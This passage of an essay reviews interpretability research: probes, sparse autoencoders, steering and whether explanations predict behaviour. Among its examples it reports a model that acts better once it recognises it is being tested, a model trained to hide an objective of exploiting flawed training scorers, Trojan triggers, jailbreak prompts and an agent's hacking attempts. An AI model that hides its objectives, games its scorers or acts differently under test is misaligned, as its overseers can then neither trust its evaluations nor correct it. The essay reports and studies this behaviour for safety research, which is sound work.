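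A developer who only wanted to prevent these errors could have software check each action against the list. The study is more useful as a test of explanation, which the methods mostly failed. They could often detect the decision and change it, but not show how the model had made it. The evidence comes from one kind of failure in one model, which is small by current standards. An SAE trained on agents' activity might also find better features. But the model's small size makes the result more worrying, since size was not the main obstacle.

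### What simple cases can teach

Defenders of small studies often compare them to biology. In the early twentieth century, Thomas Hunt Morgan and his students used fruit flies to show that genes lie on chromosomes, and the same turned out to be true of people. The finding carried over because flies and people inherited this arrangement from a common ancestor. Language models have no common ancestor, but most share a basic design, a training method and much of their training text.

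Whether the comparison holds is therefore an empirical question. Räuker and colleagues point out that studying one network thoroughly is more likely to give general insights if different networks learn similar features. Induction heads are an encouraging example, because researchers described them in two-layer models and then found them in much larger ones. However, the 50 retrained copies of the card-shuffling network varied in which matrices they used. Aghzal and colleagues consider it an open question whether a planning circuit in an agent that browses the web would have an equivalent in one that writes code.

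A second defence is that researchers need to check their methods on cases where they know the answer. This is true, but the cases need not be small, because a person who implants a flaw in a complicated network still knows what the flaw is. Räuker and colleagues endorsed a proposal to implant flaws and see whether a method helps people find them. Casper later worked on a benchmark of this kind, using Trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off.

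Testing a method against known answers can still make it look better than it is. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied whether methods can separate concepts that researchers have specified in advance, and stressed the need to test several concepts together. A feature that seems to control the mood of a text might also change its topic, which a test of mood alone would miss. Aghzal and colleagues want a benchmark that specifies both an agent's failure and what triggered it, and report that none exists.

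The criticism that researchers study only small models is out of date. Anthropic has used circuit tracing on Claude 3.5 Haiku and a sparse autoencoder on Claude Mythos Preview, which was acting as an agent when it made its hacking attempts. But Anthropic chose what to study and publish, and outsiders cannot repeat the work without the models' weights. Independent researchers still tend to study small open models, partly because they have limited computing power. Aghzal and colleagues, for example, ran all their experiments on a single graphics processor.

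### What has carried over

Methods have carried over to large models better than particular explanations have. In the talk *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, the researcher Atticus Geiger says that the approach to predicting what a model will do has changed little since about 2016. Researchers still rely on probes. Patching also worked on Chinchilla much as it had on GPT-2.

Explanations have a more mixed record. Given what researchers knew about induction heads, Lieberum and colleagues might have expected Chinchilla to copy each letter to the text of its answer and retrieve it from there, but they found that the heads attended directly to the letters. Their explanation held when they replaced the exam questions with a made-up quiz that required no knowledge, and the components involved were largely the same, but it did not hold when they changed the letters labelling the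 answers.

This kind of failure takes little work to detect. Lieberum and colleagues found one by relabelling the answers, and Aghzal and colleagues found another by reformatting a list. Neither test needed a larger model or a new theory, and researchers could run similar tests on most circuits and steering directions before claiming that they apply more widely.

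## Does understanding the parts make behaviour predictable?

An explanation of a circuit may hold up when researchers relabel the answers or reformat the prompt, and still not tell anyone what the whole model will do. The argument for this gap has three premises:

1. A model's behaviour depends on how its components combine, as well as on what each one does.
2. Researchers usually explain components one at a time, and only approximately.
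3. Small errors in these explanations, or interactions that nobody has studied, can change the final output.

So an accurate account of a model's components does not guarantee accurate predictions of its behaviour. Most interpretability researchers would accept this, but they disagree about how large the gap usually is between understanding the components and predicting behaviour.

Suppose a model's calculation has 100 steps, and a researcher's description of each step is right for 99% of inputs. If the errors are independent and any one of them makes her prediction wrong, she will predict correctly for about 37% of inputs (0.99^100). This figure depends heavily on the assumptions.

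| How the errors behave | Inputs predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| All 100 descriptions fail on the same inputs | 99% |
| Errors are independent, and any one spoils the answer | 37% |
| No two descriptions fail on the same input, and any error spoils the answer | 0% |
| Errors are independent, and each flips a yes-or-no answer, so that two errors cancel out | 57% |

The effects of numerical errors vary just as much. If an output is the sum of 100 equal contributions, and each estimate is off by about 1% in a random direction, the total is off by about 0.1%. But if each of 100 steps multiplies the result of the last, and every estimate is 1% too high, the final figure is about 2.7 times the correct value. Neural networks add contributions within layers and pass results between them, so errors can cancel or compound. A small error can change the answer when two tokens are nearly tied, but it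 makes no difference if the same token still has the highest score.

Researchers therefore have to measure the size of the gap, because they can't work it out from the accuracy of the parts. In Anthropic's tests of circuit tracing, the corrected copy drifted from the original model over successive layers, so the errors did compound in that case.

### A chip whose workings are known

It is hard to tell how much a method reveals about a brain or a language model, because nobody fully knows how either works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by applying the methods of neuroscience to a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in early Apple and Atari machines. Another team had already photographed the chip and mapped its connections, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all 3,510 transistors while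 it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall. They treated each game as a behaviour.

Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time from a simulated microprocessor and checked whether each of three video games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. A transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong performs a much simpler function that the game happens to need, such as helping to add two numbers. Calling it a "Donkey Kong transistor", as the usual logic of such experiments suggests, would not help predict whether a fourth game would run without it.

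Another analysis sorted the transistors into types by their connections, although the chip has only one physical type. Some of the groups matched real roles, such as storing a value, but they didn't reveal how the chip works. A computer science student would explain, with barely a mention of transistors, that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next.

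Complete knowledge of the parts can be useful for prediction. Jonas and Kording could simulate the chip perfectly because they had every connection and knew what a transistor does. But the methods did not produce a description short enough for a person to use. Interpretability researchers are in a similar position, since they have all of a model's weights and can run it whenever they like.

Interpretability researchers have some advantages. Jonas and Kording thought that removing transistors would have taught them more if the chip had repeated a single operation, and language model researchers can choose similarly narrow tasks. They can also patch activations, as well as remove components. An earlier parable, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, offers them some support. In it, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that those with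 faulty displays share damage to the video card. She is right that the card is necessary, but she doesn't know how it produces a picture. The moral is that neuroscience needs more theory about mechanisms, which interpretability researchers are trying to supply for AI.

### Locating a fact and changing it

Researchers who claim to have found where a model stores a fact often test the claim by editing the weights there, for example so that the model puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that locating a fact did not show where best to edit it. A successful edit does not show whether edits work better where the evidence of location is stronger, whether the change had to be made in that place, or whether another place would have been better.

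The small network with output h1 − 2 × h2 shows why. For the input (1,1), h2 brings the output down to 0. Someone who wants that output to be 1 could halve the activation of h2, or leave h2 alone and change the last step to h1 − h2. The two edits have exactly the same result, so success with the first would not rule out the second.

The original claims about location could still be true. Patching tests which components carry a piece of information during a normal run, whereas editing tests where a permanent change will have the desired effect. A researcher who has answered the first question still has to test the second, but many papers had treated the edit as confirmation of the location.

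### Networks that compensate for damage

Predicting the effect of removing a component is harder if the rest of the network adjusts. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers ablated one attention layer in a language model recalling facts, another layer compensated.

In an invented example, one layer adds 3 to the score of the right answer and a later layer adds 1, for a total of 4. A researcher ablates the first layer and expects the score to fall to 1. But the later layer now adds 2.5, so the score falls only to 2.5. Her prediction was wrong even though she had correctly measured what the first layer contributed. If she had relied on the ablation alone, she would have concluded that the layer contributed 1.5, half the actual amount.

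*The Hydra Effect* reports this compensation even in models trained without dropout, a technique that can encourage backups to develop by randomly switching off parts of a network during training. Late MLP layers also tended to lower the score of the most likely next token, so an earlier layer's contribution may not reach the output in full.

Ablating a layer usually affected only a small number of later layers, so predicting behaviour may not require considering every possible interaction. Researchers still have to find the interactions that matter, and testing components one at a time can miss them.

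### Predicting which rule a model has learned

Most tests in interpretability check predictions about what will happen if researchers interfere with a network. A safety team would also like to know what an untouched network will do with unfamiliar inputs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether interpretability can predict this by training 270 small transformers to classify sequences of brackets.

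The training data fitted two rules. Under the counting rule, a sequence is valid if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, at every point in the sequence,

number opened so far ≥ number closed so far.

| Sequence | Valid by counting | Valid by nesting | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()()) | Yes | Yes | Training |
|(( | No | No | Training |
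| ))(( | Yes | No | Final test only |

All the models learned to judge at least 99% of ordinary sequences correctly, but their judgements differed on sequences like the last one. Li and colleagues tried to predict how each model would judge these using only its attention on ordinary sequences. They searched for attention heads that distinguished the places where too many brackets had closed from the other places. They expected a model with such a head to follow the nesting rule.

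This worked fairly well. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the final test. The method missed about a third of the models that followed it. (Models with one layer never learned the nesting rule and never had such a head.)

Li and colleagues also compared the heads with a simple method that used only the training settings, such as the number of layers. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, so guessing would score 0.5.

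| Basis of the prediction | New models, familiar settings | New models, unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Looking inside the models was only necessary when the settings were unfamiliar. The settings were then almost useless for prediction, but the heads still gave a moderately good prediction.

To test whether the telltale patterns were responsible for the nesting rule, the researchers forced every head to spread its attention evenly. For one type of head, this made models follow the rule less, as expected, but for a more common type, it surprisingly made them follow the rule more. Heads of the more common type were a good sign that a model had learned the rule, but their attention interfered with following it.

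The same intervention reduced accuracy on ordinary sequences by only 0.6% on average, and its effect there was weakly correlated with its effect on the final test (0.24, where 1 would be a perfect match). A researcher who tested only ordinary sequences would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered. Some one-layer models also classified sequences in the final test by whether the first bracket was an opening one. They could not have relied on this rule for ordinary sequences, because it would have given too many wrong answers.

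These results support the critics' argument, since a causal test on familiar data gave little information about unfamiliar data. They also show that a good prediction need not come from a correct account of the mechanism. A falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it, but the link may break, and someone who does not know why it holds may not foresee this. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) similarly argues, in general terms, that "understanding cannot be read off from predictive success alone".

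Li and colleagues also found a predictive attention pattern in a second group, 79 models that turned English statements into questions. Ablating the relevant heads in these models made almost no difference, so the reversal in the bracket models may not be typical. The method also requires many similar models whose behaviour researchers already know, so a company about to release one large model would find it hard to use.

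### Scoring predictions

The Brier score is a standard way to score forecasts that come with probabilities. For each forecast, one takes the difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and squares it. The score is the average:

Brier score = average of (p − y)².

Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25.

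The position paper *Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved* proposes a Predictive Understanding Benchmark, which would score methods of any kind in four increasingly difficult settings. The hardest would test whether a method carries over to a different model. In a pilot on Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model, a probe scored 0.501 on out-of-distribution questions, while a method based on the model's observable behaviour scored 0.104.

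The probe's error of 0.501 is twice what it would have got by always saying 50%, although the paper describes it as chance. A forecaster who was always completely certain and right half the time would get about 0.5. The probe may therefore have been overconfident as well as uninformative, and adjusting its probabilities could have removed much of the error.

The score of 0.104 should also be compared with a baseline. If a model answers only 12% of questions correctly, a forecaster who gives every answer a 12% chance of being right scores 0.106 without knowing anything about the individual questions. The pilot is a reason to run the full benchmark, but it is weak evidence that behavioural methods predict better in general. It is even weaker evidence about mechanistic explanations, since the internal method it tested was only a probe.

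More broadly, the paper argues that people apply a double standard. Employers trust people with dangerous jobs because of how they behave, without scanning their brains, and doctors prescribe lithium without a complete account of how it works. This is a good argument against requiring a *complete* mechanistic account of an AI system, but a less persuasive one for relying on behaviour alone. Doctors can learn from earlier patients because human bodies are much alike, whereas a new AI model may differ in important ways from earlier ones.

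### Is it quicker to run the model?

Some critics go further and doubt that any explanation could predict a complex agent efficiently. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be far in the future without working through every moment in between. Other systems may be computationally irreducible, meaning that they offer no such shortcut. If advanced AI agents are like this, the best way to predict what one will do in a given situation is to run it in that situation.

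This argument relies on an analogy with ecosystems and brains, not on a proof about neural networks. It also concerns exact predictions, when rougher ones may be enough. An ecologist may not know which tree will fill a particular gap in a forest but still be able to predict roughly which species will dominate. Similarly, a programmer who writes a strong chess program usually can't predict its next move without running it, but she can predict that it will beat her.

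Safety questions often require only rough predictions. A developer may not need to know every word an agent will write if she can tell whether it will delete files without permission. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives a reason to doubt that understanding an agent's mechanisms would make even these predictions easy. An agent much more sophisticated than people might consider options that no person would think of.

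Running the model can't reveal everything it will do, because developers cannot recreate every situation it will meet, some situations would be too dangerous to try, and the model may detect a test and behave differently. So even if the argument from irreducibility is right, testing can't fully replace explanation, and some behaviour would be unpredictable by either method. Whether complexity prevents full understanding of a large network is a broader question than whether researchers can predict particular failures.

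### Behaviour that depends on the surroundings

Another argument is that to predict an agent's behaviour, researchers would need to understand its surroundings as well as its network. An agent may save notes to a file, search the web or hand part of a job to another program, and then act on what comes back, so part of its reasoning happens outside the network. If future agents also keep learning while they work, an explanation of their weights could go out of date.

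In the microprocessor example, the difference between Donkey Kong and Space Invaders lies in the program, not the chip, so no study of the chip alone could predict which game would appear on the screen. The web-browsing agent in the previous section had the same problem, since removing one option from its list usually changed its next action.

The argument shows that knowing a model's internals is not enough to predict its behaviour, but such knowledge may still be necessary. To predict where a car will go, a driver needs to see the road and know how the steering works. Researchers can still make conditional predictions, such as that a model will follow instructions hidden in a web page if they look like a message from the user. Others can then find out how often the model encounters such pages. But an agent on the open web encounters far more kinds of input than anyone can list in advance.

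In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) call methods that match a model's beliefs, desires or intentions to features or circuits "too fragile" to support claims about those states. They want researchers to use the same tools as part of demanding behavioural tests across many realistic settings. On this approach, a researcher who finds a feature that she labels "intention to deceive" would have to show that the model deceives people when the feature is active, in sales talk and coding as well as in the stories where she found it. She would also have to rule out other explanations of its behaviour.

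This would have exposed many of the weak labels described in earlier sections. But it is harder to apply to the case that most worries safety researchers, in which a model behaves well whenever it detects a test. If researchers accept an internal finding only when behaviour confirms it, they may reject a correct warning. They could reduce this risk by first checking the method on models deliberately trained to deceive.

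### Failures that researchers predicted from a mechanism

Defenders of interpretability can point to real cases where researchers predicted a failure from a mechanism. Lee and colleagues give a hypothetical example involving the English-to-Spanish translation model. Researchers who had never seen it mistranslate a sentence about a female doctor might notice that its representations of gender and profession were entangled, and write test sentences to find out whether this caused errors.

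Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. In one passage, the lines were at most 50 characters long, the current line had 42, and the next word was "aluminum". With a space, this would have made 51 characters, so Haiku correctly started a new line. To do this, it has to:

1. count the characters in the current line by adding up the lengths of its tokens;
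2. compare the count with the length of earlier lines to estimate how much room is left;
3. compare that room with the length of the word it expects to write next.

Certain attention heads help with the counting by attending to the previous line break. When Gurnee and colleagues tested these heads on a wider range of text, they found that the heads sometimes attended to the symbol @@ instead. In listings of changes to computer code, this symbol marks a place where a count might sensibly start again. So the researchers inserted @@ into the passage about aluminum, where it had no such meaning. As they had expected, it drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction of the next one.

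Almost any nonsense might confuse a model, so the researchers also tried 180 different pairs of characters. Most pairs lowered the probability of a line break only moderately, and a line break usually remained the top prediction. The few that lowered it sharply came mostly from computer code, and pairs that diverted more of the heads' attention tended to lower it more. The trick also worked when the researchers asked Haiku to compare the lengths of pieces of text directly.

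This answers the claim that mechanisms don't predict behaviour. It also counts against the broadest version of the irreducibility argument, because a person can predict Haiku's choice for this one behaviour with a little arithmetic. The failure is harmless, and the researchers had to construct it, but few people testing Haiku only from the outside would have thought to try @@ in a passage about metals.

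Gurnee and colleagues think they found such a clear mechanism partly because they chose a task that is common in training data and that the model does well. An attribution graph also helped them work out which quantities to look for. They had first tried probing and patching without one and made little progress, in hindsight because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly.

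Even a clear mechanism may have a limited range. Gurnee and colleagues found that Haiku represents character counts along a curve that partly resembles a helix. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), an idealised helix accounted for 69% of the variation in a language model's representation of these counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% when the range extended to 300. Someone who had checked the description on short lines could easily have trusted it too much on long ones.

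The second case concerns individual mistakes. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) wanted to predict whether Meta's open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly after the wording or format of a question changed. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price fell between two limits. Earlier work had shown that the model compares the price with each limit and combines the results.

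For each new question, the researchers took the part of the activations that should hold the result of a comparison and copied it into questions that the model had already answered correctly. If the answers to those questions changed as the known mechanism implied, the model had probably made the comparison properly, so the researchers predicted that its answer to the new question was right. They then replaced the dollar signs with lira signs. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a right answer above a wrong one.

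| Method | Dollars | Lira |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own confidence | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the last token of the question | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Test of the known mechanism | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The probe was the best method in the familiar format but lost most of its advantage over guessing when the currency changed. The test of the mechanism performed almost as well after the change as before, and it was the best method in eight of ten such changes across five tasks. This suggests that the probe's poor result in the Gemma pilot may not apply to methods that use a known mechanism.

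However, Huang and colleagues had to run the model on each new question before they could make a prediction. Their method can show a user when not to trust an answer, but it can't be used to predict which kinds of question will cause trouble. Gurnee and colleagues did predict a kind of input that would cause trouble, though only for one narrow behaviour.

Both groups knew which quantities the model had to compute and could find them in its activations. Huang and colleagues had less success with MMLU, a collection of exam questions on subjects from law to algebra. On ordinary questions, their test scored 0.79, below the 0.81 for the model's own confidence. They knew how the model handled the multiple-choice format, but not how it worked out the answers.

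## Is interpretability more useful than simpler methods?

An explanation can be true, and even predict behaviour, without being worth the effort to find. For example, a user who only wanted to be warned of wrong answers on ordinary exam questions would have done slightly better by checking the model's own confidence than by using Huang and colleagues' test of its mechanism.

Critics compare interpretability methods with four simpler ones. Developers can prompt a model with a question or instruction, fine-tune it by training it further on examples of the behaviour they want, train a probe directly on its activations without a sparse autoencoder (SAE), or read the reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer. An SAE takes more work to set up than any of these, since someone has to train it on a large number of activations and then label its features.

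Comparing interpretability with simpler methods also indirectly tests whether its explanations are right. Researchers cannot check an SAE's features directly, because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) argues that if SAEs improve people's understanding of models, they should also improve performance on some real task where success is hard to fake.

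### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported a test of SAEs. The task was to use the activations of Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, to detect whether a user was asking for something harmful. An ordinary linear probe uses every number in the activations, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. The team expected a probe that used only a few SAE features to rely on the concept of harm itself, and therefore to work better on unfamiliar prompts.

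They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts. Some combined a harmful request with a jailbreak, which is text meant to trick a model into complying. Others combined a harmful request with an instruction that made it innocent, such as asking only how many words the request contained. The final test used 3,850 prompts from different collections, with jailbreaks and innocent instructions that were not in the training prompts.

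The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single SAE feature did worse. Probes that combined five or more features came close to the linear probe on familiar prompts but lost more of their accuracy on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations improved the results, but the linear probe was still more accurate.

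The SAEs did help in one way, by revealing accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. The team removed these differences before comparing the methods. This probably helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned to detect brackets, so the final scores may understate what the SAEs contributed. The team thought it could have found the differences without SAEs, given more time.

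Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that work better on new data, so the experiment did not test whether SAEs find the right concepts. In his view, it tested the assumption that a classifier generalises better when it depends on a few sensible concepts, and he had never seen a strong reason to believe that.

A model's concept of harm may also differ from the one used by the people who labelled the prompts. Suppose the model's concept covers insults but not polite requests for help with tax fraud. An SAE that found this concept exactly would do badly in DeepMind's test, yet it would better predict which requests the model will refuse.

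A member of the DeepMind team replied that people need to detect harmful intent, so a method that fails at it loses some of its practical justification. He would have been content if SAEs had come a close second, but the gap was large. This is a good reason not to use SAE probes to detect harmful intent, but it leaves the point about concepts unanswered. Answering that would require a different experiment, such as one in which the probes had to predict the model's own refusals.

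### Adding SAEs to the toolbox

Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 tasks, because a poor result on just one could be due to chance. Each task was a yes-or-no question about a piece of text, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page or whether one sentence followed logically from another.

The researchers imagined someone who already has five standard ways to train a probe. For each task, this person tries every method, picks the one that does best on validation examples, and scores it on new test examples. The researchers then added SAE probes to the options and repeated the procedure. If SAEs can do something that the standard methods can't, the average test score should rise. Choosing on validation examples also avoids the common mistake of trying dozens of SAEs and reporting the one with the best test score, which will sometimes beat the baseline by luck.

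With plenty of training data, the procedure chose SAE probes for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. (Adding an option can lower the score because a method that does best on the validation examples may do worse on the test.) The researchers then made the tasks harder:

| Difficulty | How far they took it | Effect of using SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Little training data | As few as 2 examples | No average gain |
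| Unequal classes | Up to 95% of examples in one class | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the labels flipped at random | No average gain |
| Changed text | 8 datasets, some of them in another language | Often worse than an ordinary probe |

To find out why SAE probes performed poorly on changed text, the researchers looked at the eight most important features in three of the tasks. One probe, meant to detect the phrase "living room", used a feature for mentions of living rooms but also one for materials used in scientific experiments. In two of the three tasks, dropping the less relevant features improved the results. Being able to read the features and spot the odd ones is a real advantage of SAE probes, but it was not enough to make them competitive.

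Two of the researchers, writing as Subhash and Josh, had earlier published a favourable blog post about SAE probes, but they later added a note that their results were now "substantially more negative". SAE probes had seemed better at detecting properties spread over many tokens. Most of that advantage disappeared once the researchers gave the ordinary probe a way to weight the most relevant tokens more heavily. The SAE results in the first comparison were accurate, but the baseline was weak, so a reader who saw only that comparison would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

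SAEs have done best in some comparisons. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which switching off SAE features was the best way to stop a model from writing regular expressions (search patterns used in computer code) when labelled examples were scarce. Smith and colleagues consider such successes somewhat niche, because "this is a regular expression" is a simple concept that an SAE can easily capture. They argue that if SAEs were a large step forward, it should be easier to find tasks where they do best.

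### Steering against prompting

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether methods could control a model as well as detect concepts, which is all a probe has to do. It used two sizes of Gemma 2 and 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE features. In the detection test, a method had to tell which texts contained a concept. In the steering test, it had to make the model work the concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction, for example by mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in a recipe.

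Another language model marked each answer from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean,

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

which is 0 if any of the three marks is 0. An answer with marks of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. An answer that repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" fifty times and ignores the recipe scores 0, so a method cannot win by forcing the concept in at any price.

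One of the cheapest competitors was difference in means, which takes a set of labelled examples (144 for each concept here) and a subtraction:

direction = average activations with the concept − average activations without it.

The researchers used this direction for steering, and also for detection, by measuring how far a new text's activations lie along it.

| Method | Detection (guessing = 0.5) | Steering (0 to 2) |
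|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights. Wu and colleagues invented ReFT-r1, which uses labelled examples to learn a single direction for both detection and steering.

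Prompting did better than the SAE on about 94.5% of concepts, counting each tie as half a win. In the same table, a method that only counts the words in a text, without using the model, scores 0.914 on the detection test, so a high score on that test requires little insight into the network.

The linear probe was one of the best methods for detection but one of the worst for steering. A direction that reveals a concept evidently doesn't always control it, as one would expect if a probe can read information that the model isn't using. The SAE's poor detection score was largely a labelling problem. When the researchers used labelled examples to choose a feature for each concept, instead of relying on the published label, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve.

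In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) thought that better labels could also improve steering. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts by topic. If a feature was active in most posts tagged "baseball" and few others, they labelled it "baseball". Steering Gemma 2 9B with the best of these features came close to the LoRA score in AxBench but scored below prompting. They were surprised that features chosen mainly because they matched a tag also pushed the model towards that topic.

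This result only partly restores the case for SAEs, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept just the best matches between features and tags, and compared them with a LoRA score that Wu and colleagues had obtained on different concepts. The new concepts were also probably easier, since prompting scored higher with the new labels than with the old ones. But that can't explain all of the SAEs' improvement, because they nearly caught up with prompting on the score for including the concept.

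Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that comparing steering with prompting can seem unfair to steering, since developers train models to follow prompts, whereas steering is a kind of "controlled damage". The comparison is fair for a developer who wants a model to talk more about baseball. But it leaves out the cases where safety researchers most want an alternative to prompting, when a model will not do what the prompt says or will not answer honestly.

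### Does a probe count as interpretability?

Many of these comparisons are between two ways of using a model's activations. If a linear probe counts as interpretability, then DeepMind's result on harmful requests is a success for the field, and only SAEs did badly. Smith and colleagues were impressed by how well linear probes worked and expect developers to be able to use them as monitors for unsafe behaviour that need little compute.

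Marks would not count the probe as interpretability if people use it only as a classifier and never study the direction it has found, because it then doesn't help them understand anything. He concludes that when such a probe beats SAEs, researchers should lower their opinion of SAEs and also their estimate of how much interpretability is needed at all. This seems right if the aim of interpretability is explanation, since a classifier can be useful without explaining what it detects.

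Marks also thinks that researchers have often chosen tasks where interpretability had little chance of an advantage. A linear probe needs examples with and without the property in question, and it will be hard to beat where people can collect them. He expects interpretability to be most valuable where they can't. One of his examples is a classifier that guesses people's professions from short biographies and has learned to rely on gender. A researcher can read the features it uses and switch off those about gender, without any examples in which gender fails to predict profession.

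Other researchers then found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought, but not that the argument fails. It is hard to see which words to delete to separate "say what the user believes is correct" from "say what is correct". A commenter asked whether such problems would arise in practice if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability. They probably would not for gender, but when a model knows more than the people who check its answers, there may be nobody who can supply the labels.

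### Searching for a hidden objective

A probe is also of little use to someone who doesn't know what to look for. In 2025, Marks and his colleagues tested whether people could find an unknown problem. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the automated scoring that developers use during training. Four teams then tried to find the problem. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective using SAEs, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to make the model reveal it. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

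This is good evidence that an SAE can point people towards something they had not thought of, but weaker evidence that they needed an SAE to find it. The fourth team lacked both the training data and the weights, so its failure does not show which of the two it needed. Marks has since said that semantic search, which finds passages by meaning instead of exact words, was a good baseline for the task.

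The DeepMind team admires the experiment but has a similar reservation. A small fraction of the data consisted of obviously suspicious documents, and some of the solutions were in effect elaborate ways of searching for them. A model that acquired a bad objective by accident might have no such documents in its training data. Semantic search would then be less useful, and so would an SAE that had mainly helped people find the documents.

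Some newer tools describe activations in ordinary sentences. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to explain their own activations, and report that these "oracles" match or exceed the best existing interpretability methods on auditing benchmarks. A developer would also want to know whether an oracle helps an auditor who already has ordinary tools to find more, since even an accurate description helps only if the auditor can work out what to do with it. *AuditBench* (2026) has a suitable setup for testing this. An AI agent investigates models with hidden behaviours, and the researchers can add an oracle's descriptions of the model's activations on 50 prompts to the agent's default tools.

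### A model that recognised its tests

Ordinary testing had stopped working for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before releasing the model in 2025, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests, which put a model in situations where it could behave badly. The rate of bad behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and when it recognised one, it chose the most ethical action.

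Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations that corresponded to this awareness and subtracted it while the model took the tests again. The rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8%. Writing more realistic tests, the obvious alternative, was difficult because the model could recognise text written by a language model, which ruled out most of the easy ways to produce them. The DeepMind team, which had no stake in the result, could not think of a method it expected to work better.

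The 8% figure depends on what the direction contains. If it also includes concepts connected with bad behaviour, subtracting it could cause the behaviour instead of revealing it. The DeepMind team doubts that this happened, but recommends that researchers check. They could subtract unrelated directions of the same size and see whether bad behaviour rises as much. The tests are also artificial, so neither 0% nor 8% estimates how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

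Even so, the experiment shows that activations can be useful when prompts and outputs are not. It gives less support to the more elaborate methods. The researchers used a simple steering direction to suppress the model's awareness of being tested, and they did not need to explain how the model recognises a test. SAEs did not beat this direction, even though many people had worked on them partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions for abstract concepts like test awareness.

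### Better models, but not yet safer ones

Christopher Potts, who is one of the researchers behind AxBench, defends the field's record outside safety. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, lists several improvements that he credits to interpretability:

- In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method for explaining image classifiers to find a better classifier.
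- The discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to the transformer.
- Studies of how transformers represent the position of each token helped to produce the methods that let current models handle very long texts.

Potts counts informal analysis as interpretability work, including studies that rely on intuition and trial and error. That makes the list longer, but a sceptic could object that almost any careful debugging would then qualify. Induction heads are the most convincing example, because researchers had to find a specific mechanism inside a network before others could build on it.

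He is much less satisfied with the record on safety, and wrote in August 2025 that he had no success story. His example was from earlier that year, when OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour. OpenAI found the causes through informal analysis and fixed them by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. As far as the public knows, none of this work used circuits or features.

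Potts also wrote that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on large, varied teams to attack the model and expose its weaknesses. He would also invest in interpretability, to support these tests and to prepare for when they begin to fail. Anthropic later reported tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had begun to fail. That case is probably the closest so far to the success story he was missing, although the researchers used the model's internals to repair a test rather than to fix the model.

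### Google DeepMind's change of course

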